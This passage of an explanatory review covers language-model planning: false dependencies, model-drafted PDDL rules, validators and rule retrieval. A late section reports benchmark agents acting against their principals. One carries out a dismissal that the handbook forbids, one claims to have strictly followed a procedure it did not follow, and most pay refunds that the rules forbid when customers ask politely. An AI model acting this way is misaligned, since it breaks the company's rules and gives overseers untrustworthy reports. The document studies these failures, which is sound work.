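They then rescaled the result so that only its direction changed. If the refined vectors carry useful information about the rules, the model should solve more problems, and it solved slightly more. The researchers tried this at eight layers and published significance tests for four of them, each with two types of refined vector. All eight combinations raised average accuracy, by between 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points. Three of the gains were statistically significant individually, but none would remain so after a strict correction for running eight tests. Random vectors at one of the same layers slightly lowered accuracy.

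The paper's more striking figure, a rise from 33% to 43%, comes from the "attack" names at the layer that worked best for them. It probably overstates the effect because it is the best of several attempts.

Two further experiments support this conclusion. Replacing each action's vectors with their average across all the sets of names worked better than using averages shuffled between actions. Subtracting the refined vectors lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting shuffled ones. So the refined vectors probably help the model plan, but they account for only a small part of its performance. Even random vectors raised accuracy in the early layers, where the model has barely begun to interpret a word. They may have helped by obscuring the word's usual meaning, which would fit the idea that familiar meanings interfere with planning.

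### Translating the names back first

If a model can work out what the strange names stand for, it could translate the problem into ordinary words and then plan. Obadinma and Zhu tried this by asking each model to suggest a sensible name for everything in the problems with their worst-case names, then giving it the problems again with the names it had suggested.

| Task and model | Success before translating | After translating | With the original names |
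|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object, o4-mini | 60% | 98% | 100% |
| Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 55% | 89% |
| Blocksworld, o4-mini | 40% | 64% | 92% |

On the object-finding task, the translation restored almost all of the lost performance. o4-mini recovered 82% of the meanings, as judged by another language model, and DeepSeek-R1 also recovered most of them. This is odd because the models had the same information when they failed. They could interpret the names as a separate task, but apparently not while planning.

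The results were weaker in Blocksworld. The judge accepted only about half of the translated names (53% for DeepSeek-R1 and 49% for o4-mini), and success rose less than halfway back to its original level. Those acceptance rates may be too high, because the same judge had rated 30% to 34% of the worst-case names as similar to the originals before translation, although those names were supposed to be unrelated.

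Translation can also mislead the model when a task has unusual rules. This experiment couldn't reveal that risk because the hidden rules were the standard ones, so turning "attack" back into "pick up" led the model to expect the correct rules. If a task lets a hand hold two blocks, the model may see "pick up" and assume the usual limit of one. The validator therefore still has to check a translated plan against the task's own rules.

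### When meaningless names help

Renaming objects and predicates doesn't always make models perform worse. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had models write a program that could solve any problem in a domain, instead of a plan for one problem. The models sometimes did better when short symbols replaced the words, so that `(at dog kitchen)` became `(p2 o1 o3)`. The researchers think this challenges the view that models plan from the meanings of words, but they call for more experiments before anyone draws firm conclusions.

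The set-up may explain some of the difference. The model wrote the program once, and ordinary code then kept track of the situation and replaced any illegal action with a random legal one, so mistakes that would have ruined a handwritten plan couldn't occur. Symbols like `p2` are also easier to copy than 16 random characters. Xu and colleagues found something similar in *Baba Is You*, where models followed strange rules better when they wrote programs than when they chose moves directly.

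### From names to dependencies

A drop in score on the renaming test shows that a model relied on names, but not that it added false dependencies. All four main experiments scored action sequences by whether they worked, which doesn't reveal unnecessary orderings. Most of the failures reported were of other kinds. Debnath and colleagues found badly written and impossible actions, and in the example where DeepSeek-R1 gave up, its plan violated a real precondition at the first step by unstacking a block from one it wasn't on.

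To find extra dependencies, the tester has to ask for the arrows. In the server move from earlier, the model made the server set-up wait for the backup. The tester could write out what each step needs and produces, and ask for the dependencies twice, first with the real names and then with neutral ones:

| Ordinary version | Neutral version |
|---|---|
| Backing up needs the old server and produces a copy of the data. | Dax needs a wug and produces a fep. |
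| Setting up needs a new machine and produces a working server. | Blick needs a tove and produces a zorp. |

Blick needs nothing that Dax produces. If the model draws an arrow between the two steps in the ordinary version but not in the neutral one, the arrow probably came from what the model associates with backups and servers. If the arrow appears in both versions, the names aren't the cause, and list order is the next thing to test. The tester should keep the steps in the same order in both versions so that only the names change.

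The renaming test works only if the prompt states every rule that matters. Blocksworld's rules are complete, so new names take away nothing the model needs. Most real requests leave some requirements unstated. If someone renamed everything in the car-wash question, the model could not know that the car has to be there, and a wrong answer would reveal nothing about its planning. To use the test on such a request, someone first has to find the missing rules and write them into the prompt.

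## Choosing the rules to check against

Someone building a checker can get the rules for a task from four main sources, which can give different rules for the same step. In the server move, restoring the data requires only a backup and a working server.

| Source of rules | What it might give for "restore the data" | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written action rules | Needs a backup and a working server. | Someone has to write them and keep them current. |
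| Tools' input and output types | Needs a backup file. | The server set-up produces no file, so the types don't reveal that it must come first. |
| Users' own constraints | "Don't restore during office hours." | Users state only what occurs to them. |
| Model-drafted formal rules | Needs a backup, a working server and installed software. | The model can write its own false beliefs into the rules. |

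Hand-written rules suit a small, stable set of actions. Someone lists each action's preconditions and effects once, and a validator can then check any number of plans. For one household simulator, Li and colleagues needed 33 actions with 99 preconditions and 57 effects. Writing that many is manageable, but it takes someone who knows both the task and the notation.

Types take almost no extra work to use, because developers have usually declared them already. Documentation can cover some of what types leave out if the system finds the right page.

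Users can make an ordering necessary just by asking for it. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) includes a navigation task in which a player in a kitchen has to fetch a coin from the pantry next door. The player could go straight there, but the user adds, "You must visit the corridor before the pantry," a dependency that nobody could work out from the layout of the house.

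Rules drafted by a language model are quick to produce and can cover actions that nobody has described in detail. They also let people who don't know PDDL use a validator.

### Hard constraints and preferences

A plan that breaks a *hard constraint* is invalid, while a preference, or *soft constraint*, only makes some valid plans better than others. People often express the two in similar words, so a checker has to find out which one they mean.

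*U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a planning system in which users label each constraint as hard or as a preference. A language model translates the hard constraints into a formal notation for statements about time, and a program called a model checker looks for any point in the plan that breaks them. For preferences, GPT-4 rates the plan from one to five stars, with an explanation. The system lists the plans with the fewest violations of hard constraints first.

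These labels affect which dependencies count as real. Suppose someone at the company writes, "Finish the backup before anyone starts on the new server." If that is company policy, the server set-up has to wait, but if it is a preference, a plan that does both jobs at once is still valid.

Users can also blur the distinction between hard rules and preferences. In a study with 12 everyday users, five moved preferences to the list of hard rules after a plan ignored them. This makes the system consider those preferences, but it also makes the checker reject plans that the user might have accepted. The opposite mistake, treating a hard rule as a preference, is also possible because a star rating doesn't enforce anything. One participant complained that a plan had received five stars despite breaking hard rules.

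Translation is another source of error. Lee and colleagues compared 36 translated rules with versions written by one of the researchers and found an average text similarity of 83%, a figure that measures spelling more than meaning. One rule required a snack for the cook during cooking, but the translation required only a snack at some point, so a plan that served it after dinner would pass. In another case, the model turned "pack long-sleeve shirts" into a fact whose name included "for air-conditioned spaces". If no step in the plan produces a fact with exactly that name, the checker will report a violation even when the family has packed the shirts.

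The plan also goes through a translator, since the model checker can't read ordinary English. The checker's answer is therefore exact only for the translated versions of the plan and rules.

### A false precondition in the rules

Suppose a model drafts this rule for the server move:

```
(:action restore-data
  :parameters (?data ?server)
  :precondition (and (backed-up ?data)
                     (server-ready ?server)
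                     (software-installed ?server))
  :effect (restored ?data ?server))
```

The third precondition is false for this software. The model made the same mistake in its plan, where the restore had to wait for the installation.

A correct plan could back up the data, set up the server, restore the data, install the software and test. A validator using the drafted rule would reject this plan at the restore step, because the software isn't installed yet. If the company only wanted its data on the new server, a planning program using this rule would add a 15-minute installation that the goal doesn't require.

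The model's original plan would pass. If someone questioned whether the restore had to wait for the software, checking the rule would confirm that it did. The false dependency would then seem better supported, even though the plan and the rule came from the same mistake. Using a different model to draft the rules may help, but models are trained on much of the same text and can pick up the same patterns from it.

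A missing precondition causes the opposite problems:

| Error in the rules | Effect on plans | Effect on dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Extra precondition | The checker rejects plans that would work. | A false dependency looks necessary. |
| Missing precondition | The checker accepts plans that will fail. | A real dependency looks unnecessary. |

If the draft left out `server-ready`, for example, someone trimming the plan could delete the arrow from the server set-up to the restore, and the checker would not flag the deletion.

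### How often drafted rules are wrong

The earliest detailed count is in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues, May 2023). GPT-4 drafted PDDL for 41 actions, and graduate students who knew PDDL marked every correction the drafts needed.

| Task | Actions | Size of the corrected rules (parameters and facts) | GPT-4's errors | Errors per 100 |
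|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot | 22 | 271 | 53 | 20 |
| Package delivery | 6 | 54 | 2 | 4 |
| Changing a tyre | 13 | 108 | 4 | 4 |

Only three of the 59 errors were in syntax. The rest were valid PDDL that described the actions wrongly.

Deliveries and tyres both come from planning competitions, so GPT-4 may have done better on them because it had seen them before. In *TEXT2WORLD*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) later gave GPT-4 the opening of existing rule sets and measured how much of the rest it could reproduce. The average overlap was 0.47 for rule sets from earlier studies, including Guan and colleagues', and 0.04 for the *TEXT2WORLD* collection. But the household robot also had stricter physical limits, so familiarity may explain only part of the difference.

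The rule for heating food in a pan had both kinds of error. GPT-4 required the food to be something the robot could pick up and the stove burner to have a flat surface, and neither is necessary. It also left out the requirements that the object holding the food be a pan and the object heating it be a burner. The flat-surface requirement probably came from the prompt, which told the robot to handle small items on flat furniture. A false precondition can therefore come from applying a stated rule too broadly, as well as from prior knowledge.

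Li and colleagues measured the two kinds of error in rules that models drafted for household tasks. Their measure combines preconditions and effects. "Extra" is the share of the model's facts that had no match in the hand-written rules, and "missing" is the share of hand-written facts that the model left out. These are the results in the harder of their two simulators:

| Kind of fact | o1-preview: extra | o1-preview: missing | GPT-4o: extra | GPT-4o: missing |
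|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of an object, such as open | 15% | 28% | 27% | 30% |
| Position, such as on top of | 28% | 54% | 36% | 64% |
| Other relations, such as holding | 12% | 21% | 15% | 36% |

Missing facts outnumbered extra ones in every row, but there were enough extra facts to matter. The models tended to overstate positions in preconditions, which can create false dependencies. Some extra facts made an action impossible. For example, one model used the property "wearable", which the simulator doesn't have, so a precondition that requires it can never be true.

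Text2World, Hu and colleagues' benchmark, found the same imbalance across 101 sets of rules. Its prompts describe what each action is for but deliberately leave out the preconditions and effects. Without error correction, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, had F1 scores below 60% for both preconditions and effects. Most errors were omissions. Some of the shortfall may come from the prompts, because a description without the rules can fit more than one sensible set of rules.

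Correct syntax is much easier to achieve. When Hu and colleagues sent error messages back to GPT-4o-mini up to three times, the share of its drafts that were valid PDDL rose from 48.5% to 72.3%. But a parser can't detect that a valid precondition is unnecessary. In *Planetarium* (2024), the benchmark behind the translation figures that Dantas and colleagues cite, most translations were valid PDDL, but no more than about a third kept the intended meaning. That benchmark covers starting states and goals, so it doesn't measure errors in action rules.

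A planning program finds plans more easily when the rules are missing preconditions, so finding a plan doesn't prove that the rules are right either. In Li and colleagues' easier simulator, a planning program using Gemini 1.5 Pro's rules found plans for 92% of tasks, the highest rate among 18 models, but those rules had an F1 score of only 34% against the hand-written ones.

Errors can also cancel out. GPT-4o's rule for plugging things in covered only objects with a plug, while the correct rule also covered some objects with only a switch. This caused no problem within GPT-4o's own set of rules, because its rule for switching things on didn't require them to be plugged in. When the researchers combined its plugging-in rule with the correct versions of the other actions, the planner found no plan. Correcting one drafted rule at a time may therefore make the results worse at first.

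### Planning directly or writing the rules first

These error rates come from models released by early 2025, and newer ones can write good plans without any formal rules. Huang and colleagues therefore compared the same models as *planners*, which write the plan themselves, and as *formalizers*, which write PDDL that a planning program uses to find the plan. In both cases, a validator checks the plan against hand-written rules.

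The experiments used 100 Blocksworld problems, with and without one added sentence such as "Do not stack block1 on top of block2." Expressing that sentence in PDDL requires a new kind of fact, a new precondition for stacking, and an entry in the starting state that names the two blocks. The formalizers either wrote everything at once or wrote the ordinary rules first and then edited them to add the constraint. In the last two columns, they could also revise their PDDL up to three times in response to error messages.

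| Model | Planner: no constraint | Planner: constraint | PDDL at once: no constraint | PDDL at once: constraint | PDDL edited and revised: no constraint | PDDL edited and revised: constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% | 59% | 97% | 60% | 97% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91% | 54% | 69% | 40% | 75% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 92% | 48% | 65% | 39% | 66% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61% | 28% | 16% | 16% | 27% | 24% |

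The constraint lowered Gemini's score by 37 points when it wrote the PDDL all at once, about as much as the 39 points it lost when planning directly. But editing the PDDL raised its score with constraints to 74%, and error messages added only two more points. The other three models did about as well or better when they planned directly.

The advantage also depended on the task. In the navigation game, Gemini scored 57% with constraints both as a planner and as a formalizer that edited and revised. On Blocksworld problems with 50 blocks it scored 42% as a planner and 43% when it edited its PDDL, this time without revision. The gap was much larger when the researchers replaced Blocksworld's words with meaningless labels:

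| Gemini 3 Flash, meaningless labels | No constraint | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 88% | 25% |
| PDDL, edited | 100% | 55% |

The perfect score is less surprising than it looks because the Blocksworld prompts include nearly all the rules, so the model mostly had to copy them into another notation. Text2World's prompts leave out the preconditions, so the model has to supply them. A builder can expect better rules when the model translates a complete procedure than when it has to fill in missing rules.

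These scores count working plans, even when the rules behind them are wrong. An unnecessary precondition doesn't lower a formalizer's score if the planning program can still find a valid plan. Huang and colleagues looked for cases in which the plan was right but the PDDL misrepresented the constraint, and found none in 20 samples. They call the rate negligible, but with only 20 samples, the true rate could be as high as one in seven.

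### Testing a rule set

Testing the rules on plans with known outcomes can reveal many errors before anyone relies on the rules. Guan and colleagues suggest asking the user for a plan that should work and running it through a validator. If the validator rejects the plan, the first failed step is where to look for the error.

GPT-4's rule for slicing food, for example, required the food to lie directly on the furniture, although the prompt stated that it had to be on a cutting board. In a good plan, the robot picks up a potato from the counter, puts it on the board, picks up the knife and slices the potato. The validator would reject the last step because the potato is no longer directly on the counter. A planning program using the same rule would have the robot slice the potato directly on the counter.

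The good plans need to include unusual orders. The usual order for the server move is back up (A), set up (B), install (C), restore (D) and test (E), which passes even with the false precondition because the software is already installed before the restore. Three pairs of steps can go in either order: the backup and the set-up, the backup and the installation, and the installation and the restore. The plans ABCDE, BCADE and ABDCE together cover both orders of every pair. The last plan exposes the false precondition because it puts the restore before the installation.

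Bad plans reveal missing preconditions. Each should break one real rule, and the tester should check that the validator gives the right reason for rejecting it. Suppose the draft also forgets that testing needs the restored data:

| Test plan | Should it pass? | Result with the drafted rules | Error revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | Yes | Passes | None |
| A, B, D, C, E | Yes | Fails at D: no software | Extra precondition for restoring |
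| B, C, D, E, A | No | Fails at D: no backup | None |
| A, B, C, E, D | No | Passes | Missing precondition for testing |

A person should also read each precondition and ask what would go wrong if it were false. If nobody can name anything, the precondition probably doesn't belong. Readers who don't know PDDL can work from a plain-English version, as in Guan and colleagues' system and in *U-Define*, but that version can also contain mistakes. Six of Lee and colleagues' 12 users were frustrated by failures in checking hard constraints. Some of these failures came from mistranslated rules, even though the system had shown users its translations for approval.

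Reading the rules works better for finding extra preconditions than missing ones, because a missing one isn't there to read. For example, GPT-4's rule for picking up an object didn't require that the object have nothing stacked on top of it. Every line of such a rule can look sensible, but a plan in which the robot takes the bottom book from a pile would reveal the missing precondition.

Older evidence suggests that a language model is a poor substitute for the human reader. Hu and colleagues had people and a model independently look for errors in rules that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had drafted. Agreement between the people and the model was 0.10, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

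Models are better at fixing errors that a person has found. In Guan and colleagues' study, GPT-4 corrected all 56 of its factual errors after 59 messages in ordinary English. But it twice introduced a new error, so the tester should rerun every plan after each correction.

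## Retrieving rules and documents before planning

A planner needs access to the correct rules, but the company moving its booking service may have thousands of pages of procedures, too many for one prompt. *Retrieval* searches these documents for text that fits each request and adds it to the model's prompt. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2025) divides the process into expanding the query, preparing the data, searching and re-ranking the results, and generating the answer.

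BM25, a common keyword method, ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. An *embedding* search turns the query and each passage into vectors and picks the passages whose vectors are most similar to the query's, so it can match "restore" with "recover". Some agents search by listing folders and opening files themselves.

What the store contains matters more than how the search works, because different documents correct different errors:

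| What the search retrieves | What it might find for the server move | What it can help with |
|---|---|---|
| Task rules | "Restoring data needs a running server." | Missing or false dependencies |
| A manual for the planning language | How to write a precondition in PDDL | Rules that a planning program can't read |
| Earlier plans | Last year's move: back up, set up, install, restore, test | Forgotten steps |

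The model can't determine from the manual whether the restore has to wait for the software. It may infer from last year's plan that the restore does have to wait, because the installation happened to come first.

### Manuals for the planning language

Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Documentation Retrieval Improves Planning Language Generation*, tested whether a PDDL manual helps open models that write the language badly. Their fullest method works as follows:

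1. The model reads a description of the task in ordinary English and writes the PDDL. It can write everything at once, or one part at a time with the manual pages for that part.
2. A planning program tries to use the PDDL and returns any error message.
3. The model picks out the code that caused the error.
4. A BM25 search uses that code to find the relevant passage in the manual.
5. The model rewrites the PDDL with the passage, the error message and the faulty code in its prompt.

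Steps 2 to 5 can run up to three times. The researchers then computed two scores. Syntactic accuracy is the share of problems for which the planning program reports no syntax error. Semantic accuracy is the share for which it also finds a plan that works under the correct rules.

Without the manual, Llama-4-Maverick scored 0% on both measures in Blocksworld. With it, the model exceeded 90% for syntax and 80% for meaning. These are the results after error correction for two of the four models, on 100 problems per row:

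| Problems | Maverick: syntax | Maverick: meaning | Qwen3-8B: syntax | Qwen3-8B: meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 96% | 86% | 44% | 32% |
| Blocksworld with disguised names | 56% | 49% | 22% | 0% |
| Package delivery | 63% | 55% | 43% | 11% |
| Mixing drinks | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

Both scores rose, but the manual may not have taught the models anything about the tasks. PDDL that a planning program can't read fails on both measures, so a model that already had the right preconditions would score higher on meaning just by fixing its brackets. This seems to explain most of Maverick's gain, since about 90% of its readable Blocksworld files led to a correct plan. Qwen3-8B had a different problem on package delivery, where only 11 of its 43 readable files led to a correct plan.

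A comparison within the error-correction stage supports the same conclusion. Adding manual passages on package delivery raised Maverick's syntax score by 3 points but lowered its semantic score by 1. Wang and Zhang conclude that documentation doesn't reliably reduce semantic errors.

It is less clear how much the searching contributed. The paper's introduction states that just supplying the documentation doesn't help, but in one experiment Maverick wrote almost entirely valid PDDL when given the whole manual at once. The best search method also varied. Embeddings raised Maverick's syntax score in Blocksworld from 43% to 93% when the query was the error message, but cut its score on package delivery from 63% to 33% when the query was the faulty code.

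Newer models probably need the manual less, given how well Gemini 3 Flash wrote PDDL in Huang and colleagues' tests. And no manual would have helped catch the false precondition in the drafted rule for restoring data, because `(software-installed ?server)` is valid PDDL. *SPAR* (2025), a system that writes planning rules for drones, retrieves finished examples instead, to help get the meaning right. Because an example contains preconditions, it can influence which ones the model writes, and it can also lead the model to write wrong ones.

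### Earlier plans

*HIPLAN* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) builds a library from 577 successful runs in a simulated household (ALFWorld) and a simulated shopping site (WebShop). GPT-4o split each run into milestones, such as "pick up the soap". For a new task, the system finds the two most similar past tasks and has the model write a list of milestones based on them. At each step, the system looks up how earlier runs reached a similar milestone, and the model turns this into a hint about what to do next.

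The researchers compared HiPlan with three other methods. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, with no retrieval. Reflexion adds notes that the model writes about its own failed attempts. TRAD retrieves short fragments of past runs and shows them to the model directly.

| Method | Household, Mixtral | Household, Llama 3.3 | Shopping, Mixtral | Shopping, Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
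| ReAct | 59% | 50% | 19% | 8% |
| ReAct with Reflexion | 64% | 56% | 24% | 12% |
| TRAD | 78% | 79% | 4% | 14% |
| HiPlan | 82% | 94% | 36% | 40% |

HiPlan had the best overall success rate in every column, though not on every kind of task. With Mixtral, TRAD succeeded on 95% of the tasks that involved cooling something, compared with 71% for HiPlan. On the shopping site, TRAD scored only 4%, while the same model scored 19% with no retrieval. The researchers blame the low-level detail in the retrieved fragments, which can mislead a model whose situation differs slightly from theirs.

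HiPlan also took fewer steps than the other methods, by an average of 28% in the household and 37% on the shopping site. If these averages include failed attempts, a higher success rate would lower them even if HiPlan didn't avoid needless steps, because an agent that fails can continue until it reaches the step limit. HiPlan's milestones are also a plain list that doesn't show which ones depend on others.

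*Agent KB* (2025), which stores experience from many kinds of task, also did worse with unprocessed plans. Its average score was 57.6% without retrieval, 58.2% with raw past workflows, and about 61.2% with the full system.

Raw records may help so little because they contain much that the task didn't need. *TraceCompiler* examined 14,128 calls that agents had made in 56 recurring jobs, such as requesting money through a payment app. In the median job, 51.4% of the calls looked up documentation or exactly repeated an earlier call, and were therefore counted as removable. The figure is rough because some repeats may have been sensible checks after something had changed.

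The order of steps in old plans is just as unreliable. In 3,350 dialogues about travel, *TraceCompiler* compared several ways of working out which calls depended on which:

| Rule for drawing an arrow | Share of arrows that were real | Share of real dependencies found |
|---|---|---|
| From each call to the next | 58% | 91% |
| The same, but only if the pair recurs in at least 60% of similar dialogues | 62% | 84% |
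| From the call that apparently produced a value to the call that used it | 93% | 94% |

The reference dependencies were data links, which favours the third rule. Still, the second row suggests that a larger store may not solve the problem. Agents repeat their habits, so a false dependency can appear in most of the stored plans. If every earlier server move began with the backup, a model that retrieves five of those plans will have five examples that appear to confirm that the server set-up has to wait for the backup.

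Rules avoid some of these problems. *RPMS* compared retrieved rules and past episodes in the same household simulation. With Llama 3.1 8B, rules alone raised the success rate from 35.8% to 50.7%. Rules and episodes together raised it to 59.7%, but the researchers found that the episodes were useful only under some conditions. The full system reached 98.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The wrong rule, or none

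Real companies' rules are scattered across documents and messages. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E et al., 2026) uses a fictional airline with more than 10,000 documents and chat messages, only a few of which contain the rules for customer support. Coding agents built support agents from this material and updated them as the rules changed over six stages. The support agents all ran on the same model, so differences between them came from how each one stored and searched its information.

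Agents that searched an index of the original documents did worst, about 13 points behind the best designs. An index cuts documents into passages and returns the few that best match the query. The cutting can split a rule with several conditions or separate a passage from the heading that marked it as a draft. Nearly half of this design's failed checks were due to the agent not finding a rule. Letting agents search and open the same files with read-only commands almost eliminated that problem and raised the success rate by 9 or 10 points.

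An agent can find the right rule and still fail if several versions of it exist. When the agent had every rule it needed, it succeeded on about seven in ten tickets, but on only about one in three once six or more outdated versions had accumulated. Designs that kept the original documents scored 11 to 13 points lower on changed rules than on new ones. The gap was only 3 to 7 points when the builder had rewritten the rules as notes or a graph, probably because each update overwrote the old rule. Each combination had only one run, so small differences may be due to chance.

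An outdated rule can create a false dependency. Suppose users had to install version 3 of the booking software before restoring data, because installation created the database. Version 4 removed that requirement, but its manual uses nearly the same words, so a search for "restore booking data" may return the page for version 3. The model then makes the restore depend on the installation and can cite a genuine company document as the reason.

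A better similarity search wouldn't fix this, because the old page is relevant even if it doesn't apply. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) tested this distinction by having a language model choose rules in two ways. Choosing the relevant rules scored 63.6%, about the same as supplying all of them (63.5%), while choosing the rules whose conditions applied scored 68.2%. Rewriting each rule with a concrete condition also helped. Without that step, the average number of rules selected from a set of basketball rules rose from 14 to 34.

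Sometimes the store doesn't contain the rule an agent needs. Devanathan and colleagues deleted the clause that named the team responsible for exporting audit logs. The correct response to a ticket that depended on this clause was to leave the team blank or pass the ticket to a person. Agents from six of the seven builders instead sent every such ticket to a team named only in a retired note.

A model can also search for the wrong thing. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), an agent had to scrap some circuit boards with condensation damage. It invented a rule that damaged boards must be kept in a fridge, searched the stock records for a fridge, found none and concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away. The records were correct, and the boards were in the warehouse with the others.

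### Effects on false dependencies

Nearly all of these studies report whether the task succeeded, which reveals little about extra dependencies.

*Topology-Consistent Task Planning over Cellular Workflow Complexes for LLM-based Agents* is one of the few papers that score dependencies. Its system, TopoPlanner, retrieves the part of a tool graph that fits the request and passes it to the model in condensed form. Removing the retrieval step lowered edge F1 for CodeLlama-7B from 59.6 to 57.0 on one set of tasks and from 69.6 to 62.9 on another.

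The researchers also deleted random dependencies from the graph before training and testing. This had little effect on which tools the model chose, but it badly damaged the edges:

| Dependencies deleted | AI-model tasks: step F1 | AI-model tasks: edge F1 | Multimedia tasks: step F1 | Multimedia tasks: edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4 | 59.6 | 89.1 | 69.6 |
| 10% | 82.0 | 53.5 | 87.5 | 61.0 |
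| 20% | 80.8 | 44.2 | 87.8 | 59.0 |
| 50% | 80.5 | 31.6 | 87.7 | 43.4 |

So the quality of the retrieved graph matters a great deal for dependencies, at least with this old model. But the researchers report only F1 for the edges in this test, so it isn't clear whether extra edges or missing edges increased. The model also returns only a list of tools, and the evaluation works out the edges from that list, so the score doesn't measure which dependencies the model itself would have predicted. It is also unclear which kind of error became less common when retrieved examples improved GPT-4o's answers to the recipe questions.

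Retrieval may work better on missing dependencies than on extra ones, because procedures state what people have to do but rarely list which steps can happen in any order. A page that reads "restoring data needs a running server" gives the model the missing arrow B→D, but a page is unlikely to mention that setting up the server doesn't need the backup. If a search finds no rule connecting those two steps, the model can't easily tell whether no rule exists or the search missed it.

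Builders can measure the effect of retrieval on their own tasks by asking the model for a plan's dependencies with and without the retrieved text, then counting extra and missing edges separately. In the server move, if retrieval added the missing edge B→D and changed nothing else, edge F1 would rise from 0.73 to 0.83 even though both false dependencies remained.

It would also help if a company listed all of each step's requirements in the store and stated that the list is complete, as in "Setting up a server needs a new machine and nothing else." That gives the model grounds for leaving an arrow out. Someone then has to keep the list complete, which is harder than adding a rule whenever a problem comes up.

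### Rules that the model finds and ignores

Models sometimes ignore rules in their prompts, including retrieved ones. In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) gave agents routine office work in fictional companies, each with a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. They changed the rules for every task so that a model couldn't rely on a handbook it had seen before. A program checked whether the agent had done everything the handbook required and nothing it prohibited.

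The best of 30 model configurations, Claude Fable 5 with maximum reasoning, passed 36.2% of its attempts in July 2026. An attempt had to pass every check. Allowing one failed check per attempt roughly doubled the leading scores, but the failed check was often important, such as an approval.

One handbook prohibited dismissing anyone without written authorisation from either of two named people. A vice-president who was not one of them emailed an order to dismiss an employee immediately. GPT-5.5 carried out the order in every attempt the researchers examined. In one attempt, its plan did not make the dismissal depend on authorisation, even though the model had read the rule, searched for the authorisation and found none.

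Claude Opus 4.8 made a subtler mistake with a $7,500 expense that needed a manager's approval. It found an approval posted by the junior analyst who had spent the money, looked up the analyst, and still wrongly concluded that the analyst was the finance controller. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent an insurer a request based on an expired lab result without opening the file, then reported that it had strictly followed the procedure. Failing agents usually found the handbook and cited the right sections, so better searching would have prevented few of these errors.

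Other studies report the same failure. Agents in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* retrieved the correct rules on profit margins and delivery times, then left them out of their purchasing decisions. The airline's support agents failed about four in ten tickets even when they had every rule they needed, although some of these tickets failed because the agent didn't ask the customer for a necessary detail.

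Retrieval can't ensure that a plan follows the rules because it only changes the prompt. A rule in the prompt makes a compliant plan more likely, but the model can still write a plan that breaks it, and nothing blocks the next action. The model may also skip the search. *PolicyBank* (2026) tells its agent to call a rule-search tool before helping with each new request, but that instruction is also only text in the prompt.

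This may be good enough for a preference, but a hard constraint needs a separate check before the action, especially if the action can't be undone. When customers who weren't entitled to a refund or credit politely asked the airline's support agents for an exception, about nine in ten agents paid, even with the rule available. Most of the few that refused had a step-by-step checklist of preconditions that their builders had added.

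*PolicyGuard* (2026) puts such a check between the agent and its tools. Before any action that changes something, a second model reads the conversation, the policy and a checklist for that tool. It either lets the action through or blocks it and names the missing requirement. The second model can make mistakes too, so Panavas and colleagues recommend enforcing hard rules with ordinary code where possible. For example, a program that requires one of two names on an authorisation will reject any other name, including a vice-president's.

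The check should get its rules independently of the planner. If both use the page for version 3 of the booking software, the check will repeat the planner's mistake. A person can prevent this by keeping a short list of the current hard rules and giving the check that list instead of search results.

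## Checking for broken rules and for dependencies no rule requires

A program that looks for an authorised name on a dismissal checks one action against one rule. A program that has the preconditions and effects of every step can check a whole plan before work starts. Validators do this to find steps that break a rule. Finding dependencies that no rule requires takes a different test, which planning researchers developed to make plans more flexible.

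### How a validator checks a plan

A validator keeps a list of the facts that are currently true and updates it as it goes through the plan:

1. Start with the facts in the initial state.
2. Look up the next step's preconditions. If one of them is not true, stop and report the step and the missing fact.
3. Otherwise, apply the step's effects by adding the facts it makes true and deleting the ones it makes false. Everything else stays as it was.
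4. Do the same for each remaining step.
5. After the last step, check that the goal is true.

These are the rules for moving the booking service, written out in full:

| Step | Must be true first | Becomes true |
|---|---|---|
| A. Back up the data | nothing | data backed up |
| B. Set up the server | nothing | server ready |
| C. Install the software | server ready | software installed |
| D. Restore the data | data backed up, server ready | data restored |
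| E. Test | software installed, data restored | service tested |

The sequence A, B, C, D, E passes. The sequence A, D, B, C, E fails at its second step because the server isn't ready when the restore begins. The validator stops at the first error, so the plan may have more errors in later steps.

The goal check is also needed because a plan can follow every rule without reaching the goal. A move that ended after the restore would break no rule, but it would leave the service untested. In the study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite wrote plans for solvable tasks with no special prompting. Of these plans, 45% contained only possible actions, but just 25% reached the goal.

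### 1,800 validated attempts

That study, from October 2026, used a validator to compare planning ahead with acting step by step. The researchers wrote 50 tasks, ten of them impossible, in five settings: Blocksworld, moving balls with a two-handed robot, delivering packages, balancing traffic between servers, and placing hospital patients in beds. The models read each task in ordinary English, while a hidden PDDL description determined whether each action was allowed.

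In 1,200 attempts, the model had to write the whole plan in advance or declare the task impossible. In the other 600, it worked as an agent that could either look at the current state or take an action, and an impossible action ended the attempt. The table shows each model's best result on the 40 solvable tasks:

| Model | Planning ahead | Acting step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40% |
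| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25% | 13% |

None of these is among the strongest current models. The researchers chose models without reasoning training because most of the prompting methods they wanted to test were designed for them. The newer reasoning models in Corrêa and colleagues' tests solved much harder problems, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

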